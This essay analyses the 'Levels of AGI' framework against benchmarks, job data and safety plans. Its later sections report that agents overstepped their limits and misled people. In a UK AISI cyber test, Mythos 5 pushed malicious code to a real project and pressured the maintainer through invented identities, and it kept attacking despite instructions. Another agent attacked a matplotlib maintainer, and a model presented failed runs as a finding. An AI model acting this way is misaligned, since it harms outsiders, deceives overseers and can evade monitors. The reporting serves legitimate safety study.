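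One test in AGI Society's comparison does set a pass mark for breadth. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who responded to Huang's claim, and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had proposed ten very different tasks and said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Their test has a task list and a required share, the two things missing from the definition of Level 3, but it doesn't set a percentile. AGI Society concludes that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists.

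Tests based on paid work come closer to the comparison that Level 3 requires. The Remote Labor Index gives AI systems real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, data analysis and web development. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, and a system's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, when Claude Fable 5 took the lead.

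If the professional on each project is drawn at random from the people who do such work, a system at the 90th percentile, where Level 3 begins, would match or beat the professional nine times in ten. A system that reached that level on half the projects and failed the rest would score 45%. Fable 5 scored 16.1%, so it could have been at Level 3 on at most 18% of the projects (0.161 / 0.9), far short of "most".

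The calculation is too strict if clients picked unusually good freelancers. The projects also lean towards design, audio and video, so they don't represent all cognitive work. Newer models have come out since July as well. Still, the gap between 16% and 45% is large, and 45% would only be the minimum needed.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tested newer models on its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and Astra, each met 65% of the criteria that an employee's work would have to meet. They count this as failure because a manager would reject or send back all of that work.

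Some mistakes were basic. Astra ran an experiment on other AI models with too small a limit on their output, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 drew a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's style. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Fable 5.1 was reliable enough at one basic charting task that Epoch dropped the task from the test and now partly automates it.

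The next round, in November, covered the models' successors. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

Epoch's standard is the quality of work it requires as an employer, which doesn't translate directly into a percentile. If Epoch hires only from the top few percent of researchers and designers, a model could fail its standard and still outperform 90% of the people who do such work. This is unlikely for the worst results, because a competent analyst would notice that a fifth of the runs had failed. It is more plausible for coding and data analysis, where the models did better. Eleven tasks from one organization can't show how a model does on most cognitive tasks, but failures on them are evidence against a claim to Level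 3.

People who rate the new models highly also don't make that claim. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who had early access to Fable 5.2, defined AGI as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done with a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he called the model "almost" AGI because it still falls well behind people on important parts of many tasks. His definition sets a lower bar than Level 3, which requires matching nine in ten experts rather than more than half.

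Google DeepMind's researchers still use part of the scale. Genewein and colleagues refer to it when they define AGI and superintelligence, but they say they don't need finer distinctions, so they don't treat Expert AGI separately. In a revised version of their paper, recent enough to cite OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, they still judge that current models are not general enough for AGI.

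## The risks the paper attaches to Expert AGI

Morris and colleagues hoped that a scale of levels would help policymakers see which risks come at which stage. Four of their claims about risk concern Expert AGI or the levels on either side of it. The claims take up only two paragraphs, and they hedge each one with "likely". The researchers say the risks at each level still need a fuller analysis.

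### Four claims about risk

Morris and colleagues expect Expert AGI to bring economic disruption and job displacement as machines become able to substitute for human labor in more industries. They call this a structural risk, meaning harm that arises from how AI changes an economy or society rather than from one person's misuse or one system's fault. They don't explain why substitution should become possible at the 90th percentile of skilled adults. An employer compares a machine with the person it would otherwise hire, who is usually nearer the middle of that group, so a cheap system at the 50th percentile might be enough. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that Competent AGI (Level 2) may set off rapid societal change, and they match OpenAI's "threshold of labor replacement" to Level 4. These statements are consistent if displacement starts below Level 3 and continues above it, but then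 Level 3 isn't a distinct threshold for displacement.

*Levels of AGI* also says that Expert AGI will probably reduce the risk of tasks being done wrongly, but it gives no reasoning. A system in the top tenth presumably makes fewer mistakes per task than one at the median, but the total also depends on how many tasks people give it. If a Competent system fails at 10% of 1,000 tasks, it fails 100 times. If an Expert system fails at only 2%, but people trust it more and give it 10,000 tasks, it fails 200 times. People may also check its work less carefully. A percentile is also relative, so on a task that skilled people often get wrong, a system at the 90th percentile can still make frequent errors.

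Morris and colleagues think that below Expert AGI, and for narrow systems at every level, risk comes more from human actions, meaning misuse that is "accidental, incidental, or malicious". They again give no reason, but the idea may be that a weaker system does serious harm only when someone deliberately misuses it or relies on it unwisely. This is hard to reconcile with their view that botched tasks are a risk of Emerging and Competent AGI, unless relying on an error-prone system counts as accidental misuse.

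*Levels of AGI* says that extreme risks, including threats to humanity's existence, are most likely to emerge at Level 4 and above. It argues that a system that outperforms its operators on a broad range of tasks might deceive them in pursuit of a badly specified goal. But an Expert AGI would already outperform most of its operators, so this argument alone doesn't explain why these risks would be more likely to emerge at Level 4 than at Level 3.

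One can argue for Level 4 if several people check the system's work. Suppose ten randomly chosen skilled adults independently check its work on one task. If the system is exactly at the 90th percentile, the threshold for Expert AGI, the chance that at least one of them is better at the task is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. At the 99th percentile, the threshold for Exceptional AGI, the chance is only 10%. With a single checker, however, the chance is already 10% at the Level 3 threshold.

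### The autonomy scale

The harm a system can do also depends on how people use it, so Morris and colleagues add an autonomy scale for how much of a task people hand over. Level 4 on that scale, "AI as an Expert", is different from Expert AGI, which is Level 3 on the performance scale.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Likely workable with | Example risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | People do everything | No AI | Those that exist already |
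| 1, AI as a Tool | People control the task and automate routine parts | Competent Narrow AI | Loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
| 2, AI as a Consultant | AI does substantial work when asked | Expert Narrow AI, Emerging AGI | Over-trust, radicalization, targeted manipulation |
| 3, AI as a Collaborator | People and AI work as equals | Expert Narrow AI, Competent AGI | Treating AI as human, rapid societal change |
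| 4, AI as an Expert | AI leads, and people guide it or do parts of the task | Expert AGI | Mass labor displacement, societal-scale ennui, decline of human exceptionalism |
| 5, AI as an Agent | AI works with full autonomy | Exceptional AGI, ASI | Misalignment, concentration of power |

Morris and colleagues say that a performance level "unlocks" an autonomy level when people can probably deploy and adopt AI successfully in that role. They think AI could lead, with people guiding it, once it reaches Expert AGI. Their example is scientific discovery, such as working out how proteins fold, which they think an Exceptional Narrow AI might also make possible.

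The paper explains only one of the risks it lists for this arrangement, mass labor displacement. "Societal-scale ennui" suggests widespread listlessness among people whose work no longer seems to matter, and "decline of human exceptionalism" suggests a loss of the belief that human abilities are special. The paper doesn't define either phrase or argue that AI leadership would cause either outcome.

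A more capable system makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but people can still choose a lower one. Even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, people may still drive for pleasure, to teach a learner, to conduct a driving test or because the sensors have failed. Similarly, the owner of an Expert AGI could use it only as a tool. Much of the risk at Level 3 therefore depends on decisions by employers, designers and users, which a performance test can't measure.

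### The proposed link to AI Safety Levels

The AI company Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy at about the same time as the original paper. The policy defines AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each safety level specifies the dangerous capabilities that place a model at that level and the precautions the developer must take. Morris and colleagues suggest adding test items for those capabilities to an AGI benchmark, so that a level of AGI would indicate specific risks and precautions.

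"Levels of AGI" proposes no benchmark, so it does not establish this link, and its 2025 revision still presents the link as a suggestion. Neither MMMU nor Google DeepMind's 2026 protocol provides it.

The two scales would also be hard to combine, because a single dangerous ability can raise a model's safety level, while its AGI level depends on its performance over most tasks. A model could help somebody make a weapon and still be an Emerging AGI because it is poor at everything else. Morris and colleagues recognize part of this problem when they warn that the order in which a system acquires skills matters. For example, they consider it dangerous for a system to become strong at chemical engineering before it becomes strong at ethical reasoning.

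### Employment in exposed occupations

No system has reached Level 3, so nobody can observe what Expert AGI does to jobs. But if displacement is gradual, some of it should already be visible. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for it in US payroll records from the company ADP. They followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over, and compared employment across the groups since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

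They found no sign of economy-wide displacement. Employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a 15% gap in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

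Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than laying more of them off. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI mostly to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where they use it mostly to assist their own work. This is what one would expect if AI were replacing beginners' work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also report evidence that something other than AI may have contributed to the employment gap between more and less exposed occupations. Employment in the two groups had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the Covid-19 pandemic. The gap shrinks when they account for the education an occupation requires, so something else affecting graduate jobs could explain part of it. It is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. The researchers call their results descriptive and do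 not claim that AI caused the gap.

Rising interest rates are a weaker explanation, since the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. Neither interest rates nor remote work would explain why the decline is concentrated among young people in jobs that AI automates. AI probably accounts for some of the gap, but we can't tell from the study how much.

The results only partly match what Morris and colleagues expected. They associated mass displacement with a later level, and the results show none so far. But if AI did reduce the hiring of beginners, it did so below Level 3, presumably because AI doesn't need to outperform 90% of skilled workers to do a beginner's job.

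### Harm that nobody asked for

One incident is a harder case for the claim that risk below Expert AGI comes mostly from human actions. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI agents could break into a simulated computer network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, an agent went beyond its task and took action against real people or organizations on the live internet. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

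In the worst incident, without being asked, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm.

People contributed to the incident. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task seem impossible by legitimate means. But agents misbehaved in other runs where they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

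In October, UK AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), a post on what the model itself contributed to the incident. The accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes experiments that recreated the situation with simulated responses in place of the real internet. The researchers edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

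After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm that a user intends, a mistake as harm that the system doesn't know it is causing, and misalignment as harm that the system knowingly causes against its developer's intent. They define knowing broadly enough to include biases learned in training. By these definitions, the incident was not misuse, and the model's answers to direct questions make misalignment a better description than mistake. One could still blame human action by calling the institute's lapses accidental misuse, but almost no evidence could count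 against the claim if human action covers every case in which somebody set up a system badly.

Järviniemi and colleagues found the behavior in several models when they ran eight through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in 1% or less. These rates may not carry over to real use. Astra usually stated in its reasoning that its results were fabricated, and the newer Anthropic models, which had the company's lowest rates, often suspected that their alignment was being tested.

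The incident may mean that Morris and colleagues drew the boundary too high, and that harm without human intent begins at Level 2 or below. Or Mythos 5 may already have been expert at the relevant tasks, such as programming and finding weaknesses in software, although its general level was lower. The institute's reports don't compare it with skilled hackers, so they don't establish its percentile. They do contain some support for the second explanation. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 usually held back because of practical obstacles, not because an attack would be wrong, and Järviniemi and colleagues think greater capability may partly explain why those models' successors attacked more often.

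I expect expertise at hacking to explain more of the incident than general ability does, but the claim as written still fails. The claim covers every system below Expert AGI, including narrow ones of any strength, and so includes a model that is expert at hacking and mediocre elsewhere. The incident can't show that such harm now outweighs deliberate misuse, because it consisted of a few runs under unusually permissive conditions, and UK AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behavior is elsewhere.

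### Agents in use before Level 4

The autonomy table lists autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked" and ties full autonomy to Exceptional AGI. But autonomous agents are already in wide use, and some have caused trouble outside tests. Anthropic describes one that proposed a code change to matplotlib, a charting library. After a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published an attack on him to pressure him into accepting it.

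Unlocking a level of autonomy means deploying it successfully, so wide use of agents doesn't quite refute the table. Morris and colleagues assume that an AI at Autonomy Level 5 acts as people intend without constant oversight and consults them when it should. An agent that publicly attacks a maintainer fails that condition. The paper also allows that a general system with uneven abilities may unlock more autonomy for the tasks it does best, which could cover much of today's use of coding agents. The table's last row doesn't reflect this. It is the only row above Level 0 with no entry for systems that might possibly unlock it.

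The larger problem is that people tried full autonomy before AI systems reached the performance level the table sets for it. The table may still be right about when full autonomy will work well, but it is a poor guide to when people will try it. Its list of risks has held up better. It places misalignment under full autonomy, and both the matplotlib agent and the agents in the institute's test were working with little or no supervision. Their autonomy was a better warning of the harm than their general level of performance.

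### The level Google DeepMind plans for

Shah and colleagues, who include Legg and Dafoe from the original paper, wrote Google DeepMind's safety plan for Exceptional AGI (Level 4) rather than Level 3. They see no fundamental barrier that would stop AI at human ability, and they find it plausible that very powerful systems will exist by 2030. They want precautions ready before the dangers are obvious. They don't plan for superintelligence yet, because they expect capabilities to grow without large sudden jumps relative to the computing power and research that go into them. That would leave time to test the plan on weaker systems and revise it.

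Although its safety approach is aimed at Level 4, Google DeepMind already tests models for particular dangerous capabilities and adds protections against misuse when it finds them, whatever the model's general level. For misalignment, Shah and colleagues propose training models to behave as intended and, in case that fails, treating them like untrusted insiders, with limited access and constant monitoring. The UK institute's test lacked monitoring designed to catch such behavior as it happened. But Järviniemi and colleagues report that in a separate incident, one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behavior because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

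Shah and colleagues' plan leaves out structural risks, which include the main risk that Morris and colleagues attach to Expert AGI. They exclude these risks because each tends to need its own solution, often new norms or institutions that an AI developer can't create alone. They also exclude mistakes because they think ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, should make severe harm from them unlikely.
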